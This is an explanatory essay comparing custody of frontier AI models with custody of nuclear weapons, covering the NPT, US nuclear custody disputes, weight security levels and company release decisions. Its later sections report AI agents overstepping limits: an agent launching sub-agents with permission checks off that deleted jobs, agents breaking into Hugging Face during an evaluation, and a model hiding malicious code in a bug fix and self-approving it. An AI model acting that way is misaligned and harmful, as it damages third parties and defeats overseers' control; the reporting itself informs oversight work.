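# Who has custody of frontier AI: private companies, governments and the contrast with nuclear arsenals

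## What custody of a dangerous technology means and who holds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies design, store and run these models. Politicians and scientists often compare AI to nuclear weapons, but nuclear weapons belong to governments, and a treaty gives five of those governments a status that no other state has. The comparison raises the question of custody, meaning who has practical charge of a dangerous technology and by what right.

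Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas entrepreneurs and companies are driving AI. They wrote that scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few startups were far ahead of anything comparable in government. They worried that competing firms, in weighing risk against reward, would give too little weight to the national interest. They also noted that AI is digital, while warheads are physical objects that an inspector can count, and that AI is developing too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took.

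The contrast between government control of nuclear weapons and private control of AI is slightly oversimplified, because private firms did much of the work of building the bomb, but they did it under government contract, so the contrast is accurate about who was in charge. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reported that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Those figures are old, but writers still use the contrast. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat Kissinger and Allison's three differences, with credit.

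The leading companies have changed somewhat since 2023. In late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, are some months behind, but they make the best models that anyone can download.

A company with custody of a frontier model is guarding a very large file. The file contains the model weights, which are the numbers that computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can then prevent the model from spreading,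 and that users can cheaply remove its safety limits by training it a bit further on their own data.

Weights also differ from warheads in a way that matters for custody, because a thief can steal them by copying. The original stays in place, whereas a stolen warhead is missing, so the owner may not notice the theft. Afterwards, both the owner and the thief have a complete set of weights.

### The parts of custody

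When people say that a government "has" nuclear weapons or that a company "has" a model, the word "has" covers several things that can belong to different parties, as they can with a bank vault.

Suppose a woman keeps gold bars in a bank's vault. She owns the gold, meaning the law treats it as her property, but the bank has possession because the bars are in its building. She normally also decides how the gold is used, and can sell it, lend it or leave it alone. But if she has put it in trust for her children, a trustee makes those decisions, although the trustee may never have seen the vault. Others have only the power to stop the gold from being used. A court can freeze it and a guard can refuse to open the vault, but neither can sell it.

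From here on, custody means possession of a technology, decisions over its use and the power to stop it. Ownership is separate, as the example of the woman and her bank shows.

Answerability, which is separate from ownership and control, means being the party that outsiders can hold to account. If the gold disappears, the woman sues the bank. If somebody has stored explosives in the next box and they destroy the house across the street, the neighbours will want compensation, and the law may hold someone liable who never had a key. A person can be answerable for something they neither own nor control, and it is also possible to control something without being answerable to anyone.

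A nuclear-armed state divides custody of its weapons among many people. An air force crew may have physical possession of a bomb, but a permissive action link, an electronic lock built into the weapon, keeps the crew from arming it without the right codes. A leader far away decides whether to use it. These divisions are barely visible from outside because the same state owns and stores the bomb, makes the decision to use it and can order everyone to stand down, so other governments know whom to blame.

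A company that trains a closed model is in a similar position, except that it is not a state. It owns the model and keeps the weights, sometimes on rented machines. It decides who may use the model and for what, and it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. The company is a de facto custodian, meaning that it has custody in practice although no law, treaty or other agreement gave it that role.

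The publisher of an open-weight model may keep its legal rights in the model, but it gives up exclusive possession. Once someone downloads the model, the publisher also loses most of its control over use and its power to stop. A government might have only a power to stop, like the court that freezes the gold, and it matters a good deal how much of that power it can exercise in practice.

### Special responsibilities

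Custody is a matter of fact, but some holders of dangerous technology also claim that they look after it on behalf of everyone and that this entitles them to a special position. This section calls that a stewardship claim. Governments have made such claims about nuclear weapons since 1945, when Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told President Truman that American leadership in developing the weapon had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us". *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics* (Considine and Souter, 2021) traces this language from Stimson to Barack Obama, who argued in Prague in 2009 that the only country to have used a nuclear weapon had a moral responsibility to act towards disarmament.

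A claim is easy to make. Research in international relations on special responsibilities, which are duties and privileges that other states accept as belonging to only some actors, examines what makes a claim more than an assertion.

Hedley Bull gave the classic account of great powers in 1977. He belonged to the English School, a group of theorists who hold that states form a society with shared rules. Loke's *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* explains that, for Bull, a great power needs more than military strength. Its own leaders and people must believe that it has "certain special rights and duties", and other states must believe so too. The duties are to keep relations among the great powers in order and to give some direction to other states' affairs. In return, great powers enjoy privileges that smaller states lack. Loke calls the relationship largely transactional,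 since other states can contest the privileges of a great power that neglects its duties.

Bull described a role that great powers can play and sometimes do, but he did not suppose that they usually play it. Three years later he published "The Great Irresponsibles?", an essay on the United States and the Soviet Union.

The United Nations Security Council is the clearest written example of such a bargain. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (Bisley, 2012) describes how it came about at San Francisco in 1945. The planners wanted a small council with permanent members, each able to veto decisions. Many delegates objected that this made a mockery of the equality of sovereign states, and the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led a failed attempt to limit the veto. The US Senate would have rejected the whole organisation without the veto, so the smaller states accepted special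 rights for the great powers, which would take on managing international order in return. Such a bargain can therefore rest on grudging acceptance. Bisley doubts that the bargain works, and argues that the political and social conditions that once let great powers supply order disappeared more than a century ago.

Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) take Bull's idea further in *Nuclear proliferation*, a chapter of their book *Special Responsibilities*. States are equal in law but very unequal in power, and special responsibilities are a way of accommodating both facts. Powerful states have this role only if those they address recognise their claim to it. The theory also allows actors other than states to have it. *The ethics of special responsibilities*, a later chapter, examines which claims by "particular states or other actors" are justified. It concludes that the duty should fall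 on whichever states and non-state actors can do most for the people most exposed to a danger.

Stephen Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, was not persuaded that recognition matters so much. Walt is a realist, meaning he explains world politics mainly by power and self-interest. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals, but perhaps to save money and calm their relations, and both kept spending to modernise what was left. On his reading of the book's own cases, capability remains the biggest factor in whether a state can even consider a special role.

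Walt may well be right about motives, and the nuclear record can't settle the question, because duty and interest often lead to the same action. The objection is weaker on the question of standing. A strong state can frighten others into going along with it without being accepted by them, and this matters when it wants cooperation that it cannot compel. A realist would reply that weak states sign whatever strong states put in front of them, and San Francisco gives that reply some support.

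If Walt is right, the role in AI goes to whoever has the capability, which currently means a few companies and the governments that can coerce them. On Bukovansky and colleagues' account, capability lets an actor claim the role but is not enough to secure it.

### Five states with a status of their own

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, legally separates nuclear-weapon states from all others. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1969). Only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom meet this definition. Every other party to the treaty counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state and gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons.

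The test is odd if one thinks of these states as trustees, because a state qualified by setting off a nuclear bomb early enough, regardless of its conduct or how safely it stored its weapons.

According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a US government summary, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to any recipient, which would include a company. Article VI of the treaty obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Considine and Souter note that in practice governments treat this as a particular duty of the five, and that many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five are not fulfilling it.

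States can also gain recognition as nuclear custodians outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. In 2005 President George W. Bush nevertheless declared India a responsible nuclear state and agreed to civil nuclear cooperation. India's legal category did not change, but the United States had accepted it as a proper custodian.

A state can also have legal status without the standing that is supposed to come with it. Dee (2025), in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, collected 330 uses of "responsible", "irresponsible" and related words at a 2025 preparatory meeting of the treaty's members. France called itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state, and the United Kingdom called Russia an irresponsible one. China accused the United States of evading its responsibility for disarmament, and the United States called on China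 to demonstrate responsibility by being more open. No state at the meeting could remove a rival from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but it could try to deny that rival the respect expected to come with the status.

The bargain is under strain. Goodman (2026) reported in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the members' review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes. Half a year later, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

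A large group of states rejects the premise of the bargain, holding that no state can possess nuclear weapons responsibly, however carefully it guards them. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession outright. Its first review conference ended in early December 2026 with a joint declaration, as reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

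Considine and Souter set out several arguments for this position. The most practical is that even the best custodian can reduce the risk of accidents but not remove it. Nuclear history includes near-misses and crises that ended well partly through luck. The philosopher Steven Lee made the moral argument that deterrence holds civilians hostage, because it threatens them without their consent to control what their leaders do.

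Considine and Souter add an argument from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary will. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave. By the same reasoning, the world's population is unfree as long as a few leaders could destroy it at their own discretion, even if they never do. This argument does not depend on the weapon being nuclear or its holder being a state, so if it is sound, it would also apply to a company whose technology gave it power on that scale, provided nobody outside the company could check that power.

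The United States, the United Kingdom and France also appealed to responsibility in answering the ban. They argued that deterrence keeps the peace and that the ban undermines the system that protects everyone. The scholar William Walker looked for a middle ground in which states that have the weapons owe the rest of the world extreme restraint, exceptional care and real movement towards disarmament. But he also saw how a state could abuse this idea, and compared such a state to an alcoholic who fends off demands to quit by pointing out how well he controls his drinking.

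The five still have recognised standing with one another and with many allies. But their case shows that a custodian can be acceptable to its peers and not to many of the people it puts at risk, so any discussion of recognition has to specify who grants it.

### Two questions about AI

The nuclear powers own their weapons and have custody of them, and their claim to stewardship rests on that. A government that claimed stewardship of frontier AI would be claiming it over files that belong to a company. Bull's definition does not mention ownership, so it leaves open whether a state can be the steward of something it does not own, though the nuclear case gave Bull little reason to think about this. Global finance is a less encouraging precedent. According to Walt's summary of the book, the growing role of markets and private firms in finance helped dilute America's special responsibility, until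 it was no longer clear that anyone was in charge.

The companies face the opposite problem, since they already have custody but lack recognition. Can a company become a recognised custodian, one that governments, other companies or the public accept as a proper holder of such a technology, and can it later lose that acceptance?

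## How governments came to own nuclear weapons and what companies did

In the United States, which built the first nuclear weapons, contractors had physical charge of the bombs' materials while they worked on them, and for twenty years two arms of the government disagreed about which should keep the finished bombs. Even for the United States, it is a simplification to say that a state owns its nuclear weapons, keeps them in its own stores and alone decides on their use.

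### Contractors in the wartime programme

The Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that managed the wartime bomb programme, owned its plants and hired contractors to run them. DuPont, a chemical company, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bombs.

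The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, between DuPont and the government, records the company's reluctance to take on such a speculative project. The project consisted of three reactors, a fuel factory and two huge chemical plants for extracting plutonium. The plant cost $350 million, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. The government paid every cost, including the salaries of DuPont's staff, and DuPont handed over all patents and discoveries, Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950, when the company agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same basis.

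By then General Electric was running Hanford. The government could replace the operator and keep the reactors, and it still uses this arrangement. The US Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0001942* covers Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, and Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. Under it, a private company, Consolidated Nuclear Security, was to run both plants for five years, with options to extend. Private employees have therefore handled American warheads, but their employer had no say over what the government did with them.

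Contractors had some leverage, since the Army needed their engineers and DuPont could have refused the work. But a firm that refuses to help build a weapon it doesn't own only delays the project until the owner finds another firm.

### The monopoly of 1946 and the opening of 1954

After the war Congress took the programme away from the Army and wrote the government's ownership into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission became the exclusive owner of every plant able to produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. (Fissionable material here means mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the explosive part of an atomic bomb.)

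The Commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that a private researcher had lawfully made with private money, for which the researcher received compensation. A laboratory or hospital could borrow material, but under the Act "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material". The Commission could never lend anyone enough for a bomb, and it had to recall material from a borrower who broke the safety rules. Companies could keep running the government's plants if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. Even the Commission could make weapons only with the President's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

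Congress also tried to control knowledge. The Act's category of "restricted data" covered all data on making atomic weapons or fissionable material, whoever had produced it, unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission.

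Congress began to loosen this government monopoly after eight years. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let licensed private companies own and run nuclear reactors. But Section 52 kept all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, in government ownership, so for the next ten years an electricity company could own a reactor but not the fuel inside it.

Congress dropped that rule in 1964. According to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, the amending law stated that private ownership did not reduce the government's existing authority to regulate the material. Lawmakers had evidently concluded that they could control reactor fuel without owning it. They did not extend the change to bombs, which private parties still could not own.

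### The dispute over the finished bombs

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission made and kept the weapons, but the President could direct it to deliver them to the armed forces, which wanted them at once. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) covers the whole dispute. It is an account by the military side, which won, but it also includes the civilians' arguments.

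The Army's bombs passed to the Commission in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13, that none were assembled, and that there were no teams competent to assemble them.

In May 1948 a committee that linked the armed forces with the Commission defined custody. The custodian would account for the weapons and their parts, protect them, inspect them, repair them where it could, and make them available for training and scientific study. The definition did not include deciding when to use a bomb, so the dispute was formally about possession.

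The officers argued that the people who would use a weapon in battle had to know it well, and that a military under divided control would fail in an emergency. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission, was less concerned with maintenance. He argued that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because it had such wide diplomatic consequences, and that the law had given the President a special role.

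Both sides put their case to Truman on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. James Forrestal, the defense secretary, had asked for the meeting. According to his note, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), Truman said that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. According to Lilienthal's diary, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), the meeting lasted fifteen minutes, and Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic money on weapons made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought that if Truman was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb, this performance could not have reassured him.

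Truman refused the request, and on 24 July he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. His decision rested on politics as well as principle, since he told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

Possession mattered so much because there were few rules on use. The 1946 Act did not specify who could order an atomic attack. Truman had reserved that decision for himself on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the government did not write the rule down until September 1948 (The President and the Bomb, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*). Until then, the President's best guarantee against an unauthorized attack was that the armed forces did not have the bombs.

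The Commission had less control over the weapons than it appeared to. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, it had eleven employees, while about 500 military personnel guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. By 1951 at least one commissioner thought civilian custody was "an empty concept".

Truman could give way in stages because the nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate piece that a crew inserted before use, so one party could hold the core and another the rest. After war broke out in Korea in 1950, he let the armed forces keep the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission kept the cores in the United States. In 1951 he sent nine complete bombs to Guam, and he never gave the military any more. In September 1952 he approved a general rule that the armed forces would have custody of all weapons overseas and some at home,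 but would need the President's authorisation to use them. That requirement was settled policy from then on.

President Eisenhower transferred far more to the military, starting with cores to match the parts already overseas. In 1955 he made an exception for the largest weapons, above 600 kilotons, which stayed in the Commission's custody even on air bases and warships. The Commission therefore had to send civilian custodians to sea. This proved impractical, so in the autumn of 1956 the government appointed the commanding officers as the Commission's custodians, although they still took their orders from the military.

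Eisenhower ended that arrangement in 1959. By the time the Kennedy administration took office, enough weapons were due for transfer to leave the Commission with under 10 per cent of the stockpile, according to a chronology that Belk forwarded to the national security adviser (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In 1966 the Commission proposed giving up the rest, partly because this would remove 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

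Even then, some of the people who would fire nuclear weapons did not have custody of them. State National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defence sites in the continental United States in the late 1960s, and some of their missiles had nuclear warheads. The guardsmen could not have custody because they were not Defense Department employees, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

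The civilians lost the argument over who should hold the weapons, but the President kept the decision to use them. Possession changed hands partly because newer weapons came with the core sealed inside, and because a civilian handover would have taken too long once missiles had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. The government turned to other means of control, including the electronic locks described earlier, which by the mid-1960s it was putting into weapons for NATO forces in Europe. The separation between possession and the decision to use was never perfect. Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, so a commander could have both the weapons and a share of the decision.

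### Two designs that put ownership elsewhere

The US government owned American nuclear weapons throughout, no matter who kept them. Two other plans from the period placed ownership above the level of the state.

Lilienthal contributed to the earlier one. In March 1946, before he joined the Commission, he and a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote a report for a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium supplies and own and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and private firms could do less dangerous work under licence, such as research and running certain power reactors.

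The advisers chose ownership because they did not trust inspection. If countries kept their own enrichment plants and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions, and rival governments would always suspect one another. Banning national plants would avoid this problem because finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The authority would also spread its own plants around the world, so a government that seized those on its territory would alert other countries and gain no lasting monopoly.

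Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and no authority was created. The plan was always going to be hard to win support for, because the United States would give up its bombs only after everyone else had submitted to control.

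A more modest design, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), did come into force in 1958. Under Article 86 of its founding treaty, special fissile materials in the member states are the property of the Community. A private company that buys enriched uranium for its reactor therefore does not own it, but Article 87 gives the company an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as the company follows the treaty's rules on safeguards, health and safety. If the company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can withdraw the material. The Community does not own material that a member state has set aside for defence, so the French arsenal belongs to France.

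Ownership meant very different things in these two designs. The international authority would have owned the dangerous plants, occupied them and decided what they made. Euratom holds title to fuel that others buy, store and burn, but its real power comes from safeguards rules that it could in principle enforce without owning anything. The American change of 1964 is further evidence that title can come with nearly all the control or almost none. A government that wants control over a private technology may therefore gain little by acquiring title alone.

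### Who held each part

The table sets out the American arrangement once it had settled, with the changes that matter.

| Part | The government | Companies and universities |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | All weapons and the plants that made them; all special nuclear material until 1964 | Licensed reactors from 1954, and their fuel from 1964 |
| Possession | Finished weapons, at first through the Commission and later through the armed forces | Material and weapons inside the plants they ran under contract |
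| Decisions over use | The President, for weapons | None for weapons; day-to-day running of their own reactors |
| Power to stop | The President for weapons; the Commission for plants, material and licences | Could refuse or leave a contract |
| Answerability | Weapons, and a large share of the cost of a reactor accident | Reactor accidents, up to a legal limit |

Private companies hesitated to build their own nuclear reactors because one accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress shifted part of that risk to the public by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the companies' liability and had the government pay most of the damages above their insurance.

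For a few years, Britain also held some of the power to stop the use of American atomic bombs, although it neither owned nor held the bombs themselves. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed Britain's consent before using an atomic bomb against a third country. By early 1946 the two governments had reduced consent to consultation, and in 1948 they cancelled the agreement. Britain's veto lasted only as long as the United States was willing to honour it.

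The usual contrast between states having nuclear weapons and companies having AI is accurate for ownership and decisions over use. It is less accurate for possession, because contractors have had physical charge of plutonium and warheads since the beginning. But DuPont at Hanford had none of the ownership, control over use or profit that an AI company has.

### Which differences from AI are of kind

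The most obvious difference between the two cases is who paid. The government paid for Hanford, including the wages, and got the patents. Investors, customers and large technology companies have paid for most of frontier AI, though proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" would change that. The nuclear case gives little support to the idea that whoever pays should own the result. The 1946 Act gave the government title even to material from privately financed research, and Euratom owns fuel that electricity companies have bought. Private funding makes a government takeover more expensive and increases resistance to it, but doesn't make it impossible, so the difference looks like one of degree.

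The existence of a market is also a difference of degree, but a large one because of the order of events. Congress created a government monopoly in 1946, when there was no nuclear industry to object and hardly any privately held material to pay for. It then let companies in on terms it had already set. In AI, the companies, customers and shareholders came first, so a government that wanted a similar monopoly would have to take control from firms already in business.

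Copying is harder to classify. A thief can copy a model but not a bomb, which is a difference of kind, but the nuclear programme also had secrets that a spy could copy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union before the criminal penalties of the 1946 Act took effect. The Soviet government still needed plutonium, which took years and an enormous industrial effort to make.

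Anyone who steals a frontier model needs only computers to run it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI therefore has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. It accepts that advanced chips come closest, since a handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips into China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

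*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls tend to concentrate on physical things. It suggests that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on hardware that governments can monitor. Training the best models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. A model that is a year or two behind needs much less computing power, and if its weights are public, governments can no longer control who has it. The nuclear comparison therefore weakens as models age, because plutonium does not become easier to make.

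I think the most important difference is that frontier AI is general-purpose, which is a difference in kind. Nuclear law could separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones because a power reactor and a bomb are different objects. Both use nuclear material, but Congress could draw a line at the quantity needed for a weapon. But the same frontier model can help a student with an essay and help an intruder break into a company's network.

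The AI Frontiers commentators add that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If they are right, there is no obvious point at which a model stops being a product and becomes something only a state should hold. They conclude that AI is not a weapon and that existing regulators and standards bodies should handle it. Their argument does not establish this, because a technology can be useful in every office and still be dangerous enough for a government to want charge of it. But a government cannot divide AI as Congress divided nuclear technology in 1954, keeping the dangerous version for itself and licensing the useful one to industry, because the two versions of AI may be the same file.

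## What AI companies hold and decide

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card*. Both use the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, which Anthropic chooses for each group of users.

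A company with custody of a closed model guards the weights, tests the model, decides whether to release it and to whom, sets rules for its use, trains it to refuse some requests, monitors what users do, and can cut off their access. Outsiders have some influence over most of this, but usually because the company has let them take part or needs something they have.

### Guarding the weights

Customers use frontier models around the clock, so developers have to keep copies of the weights on connected machines in data centres. Some companies have also kept weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

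The usual yardstick for protection comes from RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels according to the attackers a company could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
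- SL5: operations to which the most capable of those agencies give top priority.

The gaps between the highest security levels are large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in that report.

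Anthropic's current protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that attack through chains of unknown software flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts that Anthropic admitted this in its report that month and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. That probably puts Anthropic somewhere between SL2 and SL3, since SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic had narrowed its promise in May 2025, the month it first released a model under these protections. Before then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but its record of policy changes shows that it then excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones.

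Google DeepMind has set itself a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for models that people could badly misuse. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from the September release of its GPT-6 Astra model, lists stricter isolation and encryption of the copies OpenAI saves during training, but gives no RAND level.

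If Anthropic is right about the industry, no company can reliably keep a determined government from getting its best model, whereas an air force that said the same about its nuclear warheads would soon lose custody of them.

Anthropic thinks the industry needs better security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that all developers adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under its earlier policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

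The argument is plausible, and it applies to security as well as to pausing, because isolating the computers slows down the researchers who use them. But it also means that a company's protection of its weights depends partly on how much its rivals spend on guarding theirs.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening the company's systems. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams before then, as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had postponed the corresponding physical security.

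Insiders now include AI agents, or models that carry out tasks on their own. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

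No outside body decides how secure the weights have to be. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, but it does not set a security level. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' descriptions of their security. Anthropic listed ten controls in its August report, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its network, which slows anyone copying a very large file. It blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six.

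### Clouds and chips

The owners of the computers have more practical power over this step than any regulator. Anthropic offered its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. A cloud provider that runs another company's model holds weights it doesn't own. Its contract limits what it may do with them, and encryption may limit what it can read, but it has the machines and could turn them off.

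Where models are held also affects how well they can be protected. Anthropic says protecting its models is getting harder, partly because they are spreading across new data centres, some better secured than others. The company is now building its own data centres, which will bring some of its models back in-house.

Chip suppliers can refuse to sell a developer the chips for its next model, or make it wait behind other customers, but they generally can't control chips they have already delivered. They can therefore influence how large future models are and how many customers a company can serve, but they have little influence over a model that already exists.

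### Testing and the decision to release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders advises on the safeguards a model needs, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote in this procedure.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

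OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Two days after confirming the Critical rating, it released Astra to the public but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had set the threshold itself, found that Astra crossed it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. That judgment may have been correct, but no law required OpenAI to get anyone else's agreement.

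A company can also decide not to release a model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has an internal model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that it has no plans to offer Model 2 to anyone. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Outside testers come closest to having a say at this stage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models from both companies, and both have recently let independent assessors work inside them. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its board. The trust can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

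A company that hands its model to outside testers may have to rely on them for records of what the model did. In July the British institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the open internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for somebody else's software, then used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic owned the model but was still waiting for the British government to share the transcripts when it published its August report.

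### Rules, refusals and surveillance

A developer's rules of use are part of its contract with customers, and a customer with enough power can fight them. Anthropic, for example, forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier because it refused to drop those limits.

Companies enforce their rules partly by training the model to refuse requests that break them. They also use classifiers, smaller programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Users try to get around both with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping anyway. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. A persistent attacker can still try many times, so OpenAI also has Astra refuse more kinds of request from accounts that look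 risky.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when someone planning a cyberattack asks a hundred innocent-looking questions over two weeks. To look for such patterns, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some business customers had arrangements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. They can object or leave, which gives them more influence over surveillance than most governments have.

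When a company's self-policing fails, there may be nobody else to notice. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so suspicious conversations were not flagged for review.

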